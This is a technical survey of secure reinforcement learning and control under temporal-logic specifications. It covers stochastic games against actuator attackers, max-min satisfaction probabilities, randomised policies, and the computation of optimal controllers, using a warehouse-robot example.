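# Safe reinforcement learning and control under temporal-logic specifications and adversarial disturbances

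## What does it mean to satisfy a temporal-logic task against an adversary?

A temporal-logic specification is a formula that states what must always hold while a machine operates, what must eventually happen, and in what order. Control engineers write such formulas for robots, aircraft and power grids, partly because they are harder to misread than English and partly because an algorithm can take them as input. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from synthesis, which constructs a controller that makes the system meet it. Synthesis is called "correct-by-construction" control because each step carries a formal guarantee. When chance affects the machine, it may be impossible to guarantee that the specification will be met, and synthesis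 then looks for the controller with the highest probability of meeting it.

Much of that work assumes that nobody is trying to make the machine fail. In secure control, an adversary may alter commands on their way to the motors, falsify sensor readings, interfere with the clock or act on the surroundings, and the controller must still carry out the task with as high a probability as the adversary allows. If no reliable model of the machine exists, the controller also has to learn, and it may do damage while learning.

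Suppose a robot on one floor of a warehouse must visit the depot repeatedly for as long as it runs and never enter the stairwell.

### Decisions, policies and rewards

The usual model without an adversary is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states $S$, an initial state $s_0$, a finite set of actions $A$, and a function $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For the robot, a state is a floor cell and an action is a direction. Because the wheels slip, the command "north" might take it one cell north with probability 0.9 and leave it where it is with probability 0.1.

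A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it maps the history so far to a probability distribution over actions, but a stationary policy depends only on the current state. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and the probability that the robot's infinite run has a given property is well defined.

Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error when $P$ is unknown. After each step the agent receives a numerical reward $r_i$, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise either the expected discounted sum $\mathbb{E}[\sum_i \gamma^i r_i]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, or the long-run average reward per step. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish model-based methods, which estimate the transition probabilities and use them to compute a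 policy, from model-free methods such as Q-learning, which do not estimate those probabilities.

### Writing the task down

Linear temporal logic (LTL) speaks about the order of events along an infinite run. It starts from atomic propositions, here *depot* and *stairs*, and a labelling function $L$ that assigns to each state the propositions true there. A run $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \dots$ then produces an infinite sequence of labels, and an LTL formula is true or false of that sequence. The grammar is short:

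$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid a \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \mathsf{X}\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \,\mathsf{U}\, \varphi_2$$

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines truth over the runs of a game in the standard way. The notation $\sigma[i{:}]$ denotes the run $\sigma$ from step $i$ onwards.

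- An atomic proposition $a$ holds of $\sigma$ if $a$ is among the labels of the first state. Negation and conjunction have their ordinary meaning.
- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ ("next") holds if $\varphi$ holds of $\sigma[1{:}]$.
- $\varphi_1 \mathsf{U} \varphi_2$ ("until") holds if there is some $i$ such that $\varphi_2$ holds of $\sigma[i{:}]$, and $\varphi_1$ holds of $\sigma[j{:}]$ for every $j < i$. The awaited event has to arrive; waiting for it forever does not count.

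"Eventually" and "always" are abbreviations: $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ stands for $\text{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ for $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$. Many authors write them as a diamond and a box. Their order matters when they nest. $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{depot}$ means that at every moment another visit still lies ahead, so the robot visits infinitely often, whereas $\mathsf{FG}\,\mathit{depot}$ means that from some moment on it stays at the depot for good. The robot's task is

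$$\varphi = \mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{depot} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{stairs}.$$

Niu and Clark, in *Secure Control Under Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, study tasks of this form, in which the system must satisfy one property infinitely often and never leave one region.

The two halves of the formula fail in different ways. $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{stairs}$ is a safety property, which means that something bad must never happen and that a finite stretch of the run is enough to prove a failure. $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{depot}$ is a liveness property, which means that something good must keep happening. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, formally defines a liveness property as one for which every finite trace can be extended into an infinite trace that satisfies it. The depot clause meets this definition because a robot that has idled for a million steps can still start visiting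 the depot regularly, so no finite observation can refute the clause. The whole task is neither pure safety nor pure liveness. This is typical, since every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, by a theorem that Tripakis credits to Alpern and Schneider (1985). An adversary can break the safety half with one well-timed shove, but to break the liveness half it must keep the robot away from the depot forever from some moment on.

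Algorithms first translate the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels one at a time and tracks progress. Three states are enough for the robot's task: *waiting*, where the automaton starts, *just visited* and *trapped*. Assuming no cell belongs to both the depot and the stairwell, the transitions are as follows.

| Current automaton state | Robot at the depot | Robot in the stairwell | Robot anywhere else |
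|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | just visited | trapped | waiting |
| just visited | just visited | trapped | waiting |
| trapped | trapped | trapped | trapped |

The automaton accepts a run if the run enters *just visited* infinitely often. Suppose the robot's positions are corridor, depot, corridor, corridor, depot, corridor, stairwell, depot. The automaton's states are then waiting, just visited, waiting, waiting, just visited, waiting, trapped, trapped. It stays in *trapped* when the robot reaches the depot again because no arrow leads out of that state. If the robot had turned back before the stairwell and alternated between corridor and depot forever, the automaton would have entered *just visited* infinitely often and accepted the run.

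A Büchi automaton accepts a run if the run visits a chosen set of states infinitely often. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula ($\mathsf{FG}\,\mathit{depot}$ is a standard counterexample), so Niu and Clark (2019), in *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, use deterministic Rabin automata, which can. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of state sets $(L(z), K(z))$, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits $L(z)$ only finitely often and $K(z)$ infinitely often. The robot's task needs only one pair, with *trapped* in $L$ and *just visited* in $K$. Deterministic Rabin automata recognise the omega-regular properties, which include every LTL property and some that LTL cannot express.

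### Why points for the depot do not express the task

A simpler reward, one point for every step the robot is at the depot, can lead a learning algorithm to prefer the wrong policy. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that never fails and makes progress every ten steps with one that offers progress at every step but has a 0.5 probability of not satisfying the task. The slower policy is better because an omega-regular task concerns long-run behaviour, not how often the robot is rewarded.

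Suppose the long way round the warehouse brings the robot to the depot every tenth step without risk. A shortcut passes the stairwell once, where the robot falls in for good with probability 0.5. If it survives, it is at the depot on every step. The long way satisfies $\varphi$ with probability 1 and the shortcut with probability 0.5, but the shortcut earns more points on average, 0.5 per step compared with 0.1 for the long way. Even with discounting, the shortcut earns more than five times the expected points of the long way for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

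Adding a penalty for the stairwell can make the long way score higher, but the size required depends on the discount factor and on slip probabilities that a learner does not know in advance. In this example, the penalty must exceed about 81 points with $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 801 with $\gamma = 0.999$. Under long-run averaging, a one-off penalty of any size has no effect on the average. If the penalty is very large and the only road to the depot carries a single 10 per cent risk, the robot scores best by never setting out, although setting out would satisfy the task with probability 0.9. Bozkurt and colleagues recommend LTL over hand-shaped rewards to avoid this kind of unintended result.

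Tuning the rewards cannot always fix the problem, even in principle. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves this with the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. At its home state, the car can stay put or drive to the station and back. Every correct run makes the trip once and then stays put forever, so its long-run average reward equals the reward for staying put. A car that never makes the trip earns the same average, whatever rewards the designer chose, but fails the task. The same argument applies to the depot if the robot can climb out of the stairwell, because a run that crosses the stairs once and then works the depot forever has the same long-run average reward as a run that took the corridor.

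The reward lacks memory. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) observes more generally that many successful applications use rewards that depend only on the current state and action, while many goals concern the agent's history. Both papers therefore let the reward also depend on an internal state, in effect on an automaton like the one above. The 2024 paper proves that with such finite memory, a translation into average rewards that preserves optimal policies always exists. It also reports as well known that no such translation from LTL to ordinary discounted rewards is possible in general, though this does not rule out the modified discounting schemes that learning methods use.

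### The adversary as a second player

An MDP has one decision-maker. To put an adversary into the model, Niu and Clark replace it with a stochastic game, a tuple $(S, U_C, U_A, Pr, s_0, \Pi, \mathcal{L})$. Here $U_C$ holds the controller's actions, $U_A$ the adversary's, and $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{L}$ the propositions and labels as before. The transition function now has two inputs: $Pr(s, u_C, u_A, s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when the controller plays $u_C$ and the adversary plays $u_A$. Each side has a policy, $\mu$ for the controller and $\tau$ for the adversary, and either may be random. If both are stationary, the game reduces to a Markov chain with transition probabilities

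$$P^{\mu\tau}(s,s') = \sum_{u_C}\sum_{u_A} \mu(s,u_C)\,\tau(s,u_A)\,Pr(s,u_C,u_A,s').$$

For a given pair of policies, then, the formula has a definite probability $Pr^{\mu\tau}(\varphi)$ of coming true. The controller does not get to pick $\tau$, so its objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\tau}\, Pr^{\mu\tau}(\varphi).$$

For each policy $\mu$, the worst adversary strategy is the one that minimizes the probability of satisfying the specification. The best policy is the $\mu$ for which this minimum is largest, and that largest minimum is the worst-case satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues require the chosen controller to meet the specification with at least this probability against any adversary strategy. The probability may be higher against a weaker adversary.

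Suppose the robot has two routes. The north corridor gives a satisfaction probability of 0.95 if nobody interferes and 0.40 under the worst attack. For the south corridor, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.70. A designer who ignores attacks would choose the north corridor, but the south corridor is optimal under the max-min objective. It guarantees a probability of at least 0.70, but when nobody attacks, its probability is 0.15 lower than the north corridor's. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, which the max-min objective does not include.

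The optimal policy against an adversary can look odd. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must eventually remain at a charger forever. One action reliably brings it to the charger, but the adversary can then move it away, so the probability of success is 0. The other action has a 0.1 chance of getting the robot stuck in a cell that counts as charging, where the adversary cannot move it. The controller should therefore choose the second action, even though the first would succeed with certainty in a friendly environment.

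Their game is turn-based, with only one side acting in each state, while in Niu and Clark's game both sides act simultaneously. The value of the game can depend on this difference and on what each side knows about the other. The best policy is computed on a product game, which pairs each floor cell with an automaton state so that the controller can track its progress through the task.

### Noise, bounded disturbance and attack

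Three kinds of disturbance can affect the robot's wheels, and they call for different models. Random noise follows a fixed distribution. On a slippery floor, for example, each command fails with probability 0.05, whatever the controller does. An MDP can model this. A bounded unknown disturbance has limits but no known distribution. If the robot carries freight of unknown weight, the designer may know only that the slip probability lies between 0.02 and 0.10. With a robust MDP, the designer can account for every value in that range and plan for the worst. A strategic attacker studies the controller before choosing its moves. It may leave the robot alone for hours in the open corridor and act only in the cell beside the stairwell.

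In their conference paper, Niu and Clark call the uncertainties in robust MDPs "fundamentally different from malicious attacks". The mathematical difference is smaller than this suggests, since a robust MDP also puts a minimum inside a maximum, and an unknown slip probability that may take its worst value at every cell already behaves like an opponent. Niu and Clark base the distinction on information. An attacker, unlike noise, adapts to the particular controller it faces, but it may not know the state or the controller's current command. A controller that randomises its commands may therefore gain something that worst-case planning against modelling errors would overlook.

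In an endless task, small risks from any of these causes accumulate. If each round trip carries a 1 per cent chance of ending in the stairwell, the robot survives 100 rounds with probability 0.37 and 500 rounds with probability below 0.01. Over an infinite run the probability is 0. To satisfy $\varphi$ with positive probability, the controller must make the risk per round shrink fast enough for the sum over all rounds to stay finite. In a finite game under stationary policies, that means reaching a part of the floor from which the robot has no chance of ending in the stairwell.

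Niu and Clark describe the attacked machine by the equation

$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t),\, u_C(t),\, u_A(t),\, \vartheta(t)\big),$$

where $x$ is the physical state, $u_C$ the controller's command, $u_A$ the attack signal and $\vartheta$ random noise. Their two standard attacks both strike the actuator, that is, they tamper with the command before the motors carry it out.

In false data injection, the adversary adds a signal $u_A$ to the controller's command $u_C$, so the motors receive $u = u_C + u_A$. Suppose the robot is at cell 4 of a straight corridor, with the depot at cell 0 and the stairwell at cell 5, and can command $-1$, $0$ or $+1$ cells per step. An adversary that can add $+2$ turns the command $-1$ into $+1$ and moves the robot into the stairwell. If the adversary can add at most one cell in either direction, a robot that always commands $-1$ never enters the stairwell, but the adversary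 can cancel every command and hold it at cell 4 forever. The robot then satisfies the safety half of the task but not the liveness half, so the worst-case probability of satisfying the whole formula is 0. A robot that can command up to two cells per step can reach the depot despite this weaker adversary.

A denial-of-service attack changes the controller's command $u_C$ to $u = u_C \cdot u_A$, where $u_A$ is 1 if the command gets through and 0 if it is jammed. On a level floor, a robot without commands stands still, so jamming alone can keep it from the depot but never sends it into the stairwell. A drone that needs thrust to stay in the air would lose its safety property too. If jamming always works, the adversary can jam forever, and the worst-case satisfaction probability is 0. If each attempt instead fails independently with probability 0.2 and a safe route exists, the worst-case probability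 is 1. Even if the adversary jams at every step, a command gets through every five steps on average, so the robot reaches the depot infinitely often with probability 1. This delay doesn't violate the LTL specification, but the same jammer is far more dangerous when the logic includes deadlines.

The worst-case probability therefore depends on the actions the model allows the adversary in each state and on the transition probabilities. Niu and Clark estimate those probabilities by simulation. They divide the physical state space into regions, draw sample states and inputs for each region and each pair of actions, run the equation forward, and estimate how often the robot lands in each other region. They call the procedure heuristic and note that the choice of regions may affect the model's accuracy. The resulting worst-case probability is exact for the game, but it is accurate for the physical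 robot only to the extent that the estimates are.

An adversary can target more than the actuators. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on agents that learn with neural networks: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Actuator attacks fall under actions. The max-min objective extends to other targets if the model specifies what the adversary can alter and what the controller can still observe.

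### Where the problem comes from

Treating the environment as an opponent predates its use in security. Alonzo Church asked for a procedure that constructs a circuit meeting a given logical specification under all inputs; *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) dates the question to 1957 and *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) to 1963. Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969, as did Rabin. In game terms, a winning strategy is a program that guarantees the specification whatever the environment does. Pnueli introduced LTL to computer science in 1977. *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (2016) recounts that he and Rosner treated LTL synthesis as a two-player game in 1989 and showed it to be 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the running time grows as a double exponential in the length of the formula. Classical reactive synthesis has no probabilities, and a winning strategy either exists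 or does not. When none exists, the max-min objective can still be optimized.

The practice of designing for the worst disturbance within stated bounds came from robust control, a separate engineering tradition that usually pursued aims such as stability rather than satisfying logical formulas. The secure-control work applies this practice to temporal-logic tasks. Niu and Clark's 2018 conference paper treated false data injection against tasks like the depot-and-stairwell example, and their 2019 paper extended the method to arbitrary LTL formulas and described denial of service in the same framework. With Bhaskar Ramasubramanian, Linda Bushnell and Radha Poovendran, they later weakened the assumptions, including that the controller sees the full state and that the task has no timing constraints. Niu's doctoral thesis, *Secure Control for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Under Temporal Logic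 Constraints* (2022), follows the same path, starting with actuator attacks and moving on to specifications that the system cannot satisfy together, partial observation, attacks on timing, and finally barrier functions, which avoid building the finite game.

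## Does it matter who acts first and what the adversary can see?

The max-min objective has the adversary respond to the controller's policy, but the result also depends on whether the adversary, when it acts, knows the command that the policy has just produced. If the two sides are direct opponents, knowing only the policy does not change the worst-case satisfaction probability, but knowing the command as well can lower it from 1 to 0.

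### Turns, simultaneous moves and commitment

In a concurrent game, both sides choose their actions simultaneously and independently in every state. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) defines a game as turn-based if only one side has a meaningful choice in each state, which makes turn-based games a special case of concurrent games. To model an adversary that reacts to commands, a designer can add an intermediate state that records the robot's command and let the adversary move there.

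In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other side, the follower, observes it and chooses its best response. The standard example, from economics, is a firm that commits to a production quantity before its rival does. In the secure-control papers, the controller is the leader. Niu and Clark assume in their conference paper that the adversary watches how the controller behaves over time and then picks its attack. After the controller commits to a policy, both sides can still choose their individual actions simultaneously, and Niu and Clark call this a concurrent Stackelberg game.

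Acting later helps a player only if it brings information. *Randomness for Free* (2010) shows this with a construction that turns a concurrent game into a turn-based one. Player 1 moves first, but player 2 cannot tell which action player 1 took and so gains nothing from moving second. Similarly, a jammer that transmits a few milliseconds after the robot's command but cannot read it is in the same position as one that acts simultaneously.

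### Two doors: the matching game

Suppose the robot has to enter the depot through one of two doors, A and B. At each step, an adversary unlocks exactly one door and the robot tries one. If the robot tries the unlocked door, it goes through. Otherwise it stays where it is and both choose again.

If an adversary chooses which of two doors to open at each step, a robot that always tries door A never gets in, because the adversary keeps B open. Any other deterministic policy, such as alternating between the doors, also fails once the adversary knows it. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin at each step, it picks the open door with probability 1/2 whatever the adversary does. The probability that it is still outside after $n$ steps is $2^{-n}$, which is below one in a thousand after ten steps. It therefore gets in with probability 1, after two steps on average. Knowing that the coin is fair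 and remembering every past toss doesn't help the adversary predict the next one.

If the adversary sees each toss before it sets the locks, it opens the other door every time and the robot never arrives.

The coin doesn't have to be fair for the robot to arrive eventually. If the robot picks A with probability 0.9, the adversary's best reply is to keep B open, and the robot gets through with probability 0.1 per step. It still arrives with probability 1, but now after ten steps on average, a delay that makes no difference to an LTL task.

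*Concurrent Reachability Games* illustrates the same rule with a game in which one player throws a snowball at one of two windows while the other stands behind one of them. Niu and Clark use a robot that can "move" or "stay", and give it a probability of 1/2 per step of reaching the next cell. But under the rule as printed, the robot also stays where it is when both sides choose "stay". An adversary that always chooses "stay" would hold it there forever, so the probability of 1/2 does not follow. Their conclusion about randomisation does hold under the matching rule.

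How much randomisation helps depends on the state. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman's *Concurrent reachability games* (2007) distinguishes states from which a deterministic strategy always reaches the target, states from which a randomised strategy reaches it with probability 1, and states from which randomised strategies only get arbitrarily close to probability 1. The robot outside the two doors needs a randomised strategy and reaches the target with probability 1. But according to *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012), both sides in turn-based games with reachability or safety objectives have optimal strategies that are deterministic and need no memory.

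### Two routes: a game with one step

The door game is extreme because the robot can try as often as it likes. In a less extreme game, the robot makes a single trip by one of two routes, and the adversary can jam one of them. The left route succeeds with probability 0.3 if jammed and 0.9 if clear. For the right route, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7.

| | Adversary jams left | Adversary jams right |
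|---|---|---|
| Robot goes left | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Robot goes right | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Always going left guarantees the robot 0.3, and always going right guarantees it 0.1, so left is the best fixed choice.

Now let the robot go left with probability $p$. It succeeds with probability $0.3p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.7 - 0.4p$ if the adversary jams the left route, and with probability $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$ if the adversary jams the right route. The guarantee is the smaller of these two probabilities. It is largest when they are equal, at $p = 1/2$, where both are 0.5.

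The even mixture sends the robot right half the time, although the right route is worse than the left whether both are jammed or both are clear. This helps because an adversary that concentrates on the left route leaves the right one clear. But the 0.5 chance of success is an average over the coin flip. If the coin sends the robot into a jammed right-hand route, its chance of success on that trip is only 0.1.

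No policy can guarantee a success probability above 0.5, because if the adversary jams the left route with probability 2/3 and the right with probability 1/3, the robot succeeds with probability 0.5 whichever route it takes.

An adversary that sees the robot's choice jams the chosen route, so the robot's best policy is to go left every time, which gives 0.3. Tossing the coin would now lower the average to 0.2. If instead the robot sees the jamming before it chooses, it takes the clear route, which guarantees 0.7.

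| Who knows what before acting | Two routes: guaranteed success | Two doors: probability of arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary knows neither policy nor current choice | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adversary knows the policy only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adversary knows the policy and the current choice | 0.3 | 0 |
| Robot sees the adversary's current choice | 0.7 | 1 |

Secrecy does not always help. If the left route succeeded with probability 0.75 even when jammed, it would beat the right route whatever the adversary did. The robot would then always go left, and the guarantee would be 0.75 in all four cases.

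### Why the policy can be public

The table gives the same values whether or not the adversary knows the policy. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains its connection to commitment. Write $u$ for the probability of success, $\sigma$ and $\tau$ for the mixtures that the controller and the adversary choose, and $c$ and $a$ for their single actions. Then

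$$\max_{\sigma}\,\min_{a}\, u(\sigma, a) \;=\; \min_{\tau}\,\max_{c}\, u(c, \tau).$$

The left side is what the controller can guarantee if it announces its mixture and the adversary replies as harmfully as possible. The right side is the upper limit the adversary can enforce by announcing its own mixture. In the two-route game, both are 0.5. An adversary that has never seen the robot's policy can still hold the robot to 0.5 by jamming the left route two thirds of the time, so keeping the mixture secret does not improve the controller's guarantee.

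In Conitzer's rock-paper-scissors example, a player who announces "rock" loses, but one who announces that each move has probability 1/3 is at no disadvantage. Conitzer also warns that committing to a mixture differs from tossing a coin to decide which action to commit to, because with the coin toss the follower sees the result.

The equality also holds over many steps. *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (2010) credits Everett with the proof for concurrent games in which one side tries to reach a target. Grobelna and colleagues use the corresponding property for games with random transitions. The equality matters here because Niu and Clark reduce the LTL problem to reaching a set of states.

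All of this assumes a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains exactly what the controller loses. A thief who wants the robot's cargo may not care whether the robot reaches the depot. Against such an opponent, announcing a policy can help the controller. In one of Conitzer's games, a player earns 1 if both sides move simultaneously, 2 if she can commit to an action, and almost 2.5 if she can commit to a random mixture of actions, because the other player's best reply to the mixture also benefits her. The max-min policy remains safe against the thief, since its guarantee covers every adversary strategy, but another policy might do better.

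A real attacker has to estimate the policy from a limited number of observations. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's mistakes can only help a controller that plays the max-min policy. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) examines this kind of imperfect observation. The leader does better than the usual Stackelberg payoff in a zero-sum example, but in a non-zero-sum example the follower's uncertainty is always undesirable for the leader.

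### The same group, two different adversaries

In Niu and Clark's LTL paper, the controller draws its action from $\mu(s, u_C)$ and the adversary draws its action from $\tau(s, u_A)$. Neither distribution depends on the other side's action, so the transition formula in the previous section multiplies them. The optimal controller may have to randomise.

*Linear Temporal Logic Satisfaction in Adversarial Environments using Secure Control Barrier Certificates* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2019) gives the adversary more information. The paper describes the two sides as acting simultaneously, but it defines the adversary's strategy as a map $X \times U_d \to U_a$, from the state and the defender's action to an attack, so the adversary sees the defender's action before choosing its own. Deterministic strategies are therefore sufficient, and the paper's certificates, which bound the probability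 of failure, require a single defender action that works against every attack. Niu and Clark had earlier written that a similar arrangement in other researchers' work "favors the adversary".

A guarantee proved against an adversary that sees the command still holds if the adversary cannot see it, because a blind adversary has fewer strategies. It may be too pessimistic, however. In the two-route game the guarantee is 0.3, although the robot can achieve 0.5 against a blind adversary. A guarantee proved against a blind adversary may fail if the adversary can in fact see the command. A robot that tosses a fair coin, relying on the 0.5 guarantee, gets 0.2 if the adversary can see the result of the toss.

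Treating an attacker as modelling error has a similar effect. He and Parker (2026) note in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* that a robust MDP can be read as a turn-based game in which the agent chooses an action and "nature" then picks the transition probabilities. If a designer models the jammer by giving the left route a success probability between 0.3 and 0.9 and the right route one between 0.1 and 0.7, nature can set both to their minimum, so the robust policy is to go left, with a guarantee of 0.3. These intervals leave out the fact that the jammer can jam only one route at a time and has to guess which.

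The robot may face both a jammer and an uncertain floor. He and Parker study concurrent games whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in intervals, and ask whether nature should fix the probabilities before or after the players act. The order can change the game's value in general, but they prove that it does not in their zero-sum setting. Nature picks a separate distribution for every state and every pair of actions, so even if it moves first, it can choose a different response to each pair.

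### Which attacker can see the command?

Software planted in the motor unit can read each command before altering it, so the designer should assume that the adversary moves second. Niu and Clark model false data injection as simultaneous, which is reasonable if the attacker adds a signal without being able to read the command, but too favorable to the controller if the attacker can read it. A jammer that must choose a radio channel before the transmission begins also fits the simultaneous model, but one that detects the active channel in time to block it moves second. An intruder who pushes a pallet into a corridor has usually acted before the robot arrives, so the robot has the advantage of moving second if its sensors detect the pallet.

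Randomisation helps only to the extent that the attacker cannot read or predict each choice. The robot must draw a fresh random choice at each step, from a generator whose output the attacker cannot reconstruct. If the robot uses an ordinary pseudo-random generator and the attacker knows the seed, the attacker can predict every choice, and the probability of arriving in the door game drops to 0. A random schedule drawn up each morning has the same weakness if the attacker can read it. The robot must also keep each choice hidden until the attacker can no longer change its move. Even if the command is encrypted, the robot can reveal its choice by turning its wheels towards door A a second before the locks are set.

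Partial leaks matter less in some games than in others. Suppose the attacker sees each choice with probability $q$, independently at each step, and otherwise has to guess. At the two doors, a robot that picks by fair coin gets through with probability $(1-q)/2$ per step, so it arrives with probability 1 for every $q$ below 1, although it needs 20 steps on average when $q = 0.9$. On the two routes, the even mixture succeeds with probability $0.5 - 0.3q$ in the worst case. This is the best policy when $q$ is below 2/3, and always going left is best when $q$ is above it.

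## How is the best controller computed when the model is known?

The two-route game has a single step, so a line of algebra solves it, but the depot task runs forever on a floor with many cells. Niu and Clark reduce it to many small games like the two-route one. They estimate a finite game by simulation, combine it with an automaton for the specification, and find the states from which the controller can satisfy the task with certainty. They then compute the highest probability of reaching those states against the worst adversary. The plan is good, but the printed algorithms have gaps. The test for these states can accept one where the adversary can block the task forever, and the final policy can have zero probability of satisfying the task even when the computed probability is correct.

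### The product game

Simulation supplies the states and transition probabilities of the game, and a standard translation turns the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton with transition function $\delta$. In the product game, a state $(s,q)$ combines a floor cell with an automaton state, and the transitions are

$$Pr_{\mathcal G}\big((s,q),u_C,u_A,(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}Pr(s,u_C,u_A,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,\mathcal L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

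Suppose the robot is in the corridor cell next to the depot, the automaton is in *waiting*, and the command "north" works with probability 0.9. The product game then moves to (depot, *just visited*) with probability 0.9 and stays at (corridor, *waiting*) with probability 0.1. The automaton only reads labels, so it adds no randomness.

A stationary policy on the product can depend on the automaton state as well as the cell. A drone with three deliveries to make in order may cross the same cell several times, heading for a different address each time. To follow such a policy, the controller runs the automaton alongside the machine and looks up the action for the current cell and automaton state.

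### Components where the task is won

If both sides use stationary policies, then with probability 1 the run eventually settles in a set of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. Whether the run satisfies the specification depends only on this set. For the depot task, the set must contain a *just visited* state and no *trapped* state.

Niu and Clark therefore look for sets of product states in which the controller can keep the run. A generalised end component is such a set $C$, with a list of permitted controller actions for each state. No permitted action can lead out of $C$, whatever the adversary does, and the graph of possible transitions inside $C$ must be strongly connected, meaning that every state has a path to every other. The component is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains no state of $L$ and every state of $K$.

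The search starts from the whole product game and splits its graph into strongly connected components. It deletes every controller action that could let the game leave its component, depending on the adversary's action, then every state with no actions left, and repeats until nothing changes. Finally, it discards the components that don't satisfy the Rabin condition.

### When the adversary withholds the connecting move

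Strong connectivity is not enough, because the graph contains an arrow whenever some pair of actions, one from the controller and one from the adversary, makes the transition possible, and the adversary may choose a different action.

In the earlier corridor, the depot is at cell 0, the stairwell is at cell 5, and each side can shift the robot by at most one cell. With a wall added behind the depot, the search removes the commands that could end in the stairwell, which are $0$ and $+1$ at cell 4 and $+1$ at cell 3. Cells 0 to 4, including the depot, remain and are all connected by paths. This component is accepting by the printed definition, so the method gives a worst-case probability of 1 from cell 4. The true worst-case probability is 0, because the adversary can cancel every command at cell 4.

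The conference paper by Niu and Clark, which handles only tasks of the depot-and-stairwell form, includes the missing check. Its algorithm grows a set outwards from the goal, adding a state only if, for each adversary action, some permitted command has a positive probability of moving into the set. Cell 4 fails because no permitted command makes progress against $+1$. The depot passes because a robot there can command $-1$ forever and the adversary cannot push it away from the wall. The algorithm then correctly gives 1 from cell 0 and 0 from the other cells.

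This check requires only that some command works against each attack, which is weaker than requiring one command that works against all of them. The robot at the two doors passes because, whichever door is open, it has a command that makes progress. Choosing randomly among the permitted commands, as the robot did with a coin toss, gives a positive chance of progress at every step, which is enough in any finite game.

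Two other details of the 2019 algorithm need correcting. First, it requires a component to contain all of $K$, while a Rabin automaton only requires the run to visit some state of $K$ infinitely often. If the robot can commit to either of two separate halls, each with its own depot, the printed rule rejects both. Second, the algorithm checks for states of $L$ only after it has found the largest components. For $\mathsf{FG}\,\mathit{depot}$, the largest component usually includes corridor cells, which count as states of $L$, so the algorithm rejects the whole component, including the depot. Removing the states of $L$ before the search avoids this. One of the published drone tasks contains an $\mathsf{FG}$ clause, so the program that produced those results presumably differed from the printed algorithm.

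### A small game at every state

Let $\mathcal E$ be the set of states in accepting components, and assume the search has found it correctly. Niu and Clark prove that under stationary policies the worst-case probability of satisfying the formula equals the worst-case probability of reaching $\mathcal E$, provided the controller plays a winning policy once inside. An endless task thus becomes a matter of reaching a target. Write $v(s)$ for the highest worst-case probability of getting there from $s$. It is 1 on $\mathcal E$, and elsewhere it satisfies

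$$v(s)=\max_{\mu}\,\min_{u_A}\sum_{u_C}\mu(u_C)\sum_{s'}Pr_{\mathcal G}(s,u_C,u_A,s')\,v(s').$$

Substituting numbers for $v(s')$ turns the right-hand side into a matrix game like the two-route table. The rows are commands, the columns are attacks, and each entry is the expected value of the next state. A linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, solves the game by finding the mixture of commands that guarantees the largest expected value $z$ whatever the attack.

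Value iteration sets $v$ to 1 on $\mathcal E$ and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly solves the matrix game at each state and replaces the old values with the new ones. The values never decrease, and they converge to the true ones. *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* shows that after $t$ rounds, the value of a state is exactly the highest probability of reaching the target within $t$ steps that the controller can guarantee.

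Iteration should start from 0 because the equation can have more than one solution, even without an adversary, contrary to Niu and Clark's lemma. Suppose the robot can wait where it is or take a route that succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in the stairwell. The equation becomes $v=\max(v,\,0.5)$, and every number from 0.5 to 1 solves it. Grobelna and colleagues trace these extra solutions to end components, since a robot that can stay in place can postpone the risk indefinitely. Iteration from 0 finds the smallest solution, which is the correct one.

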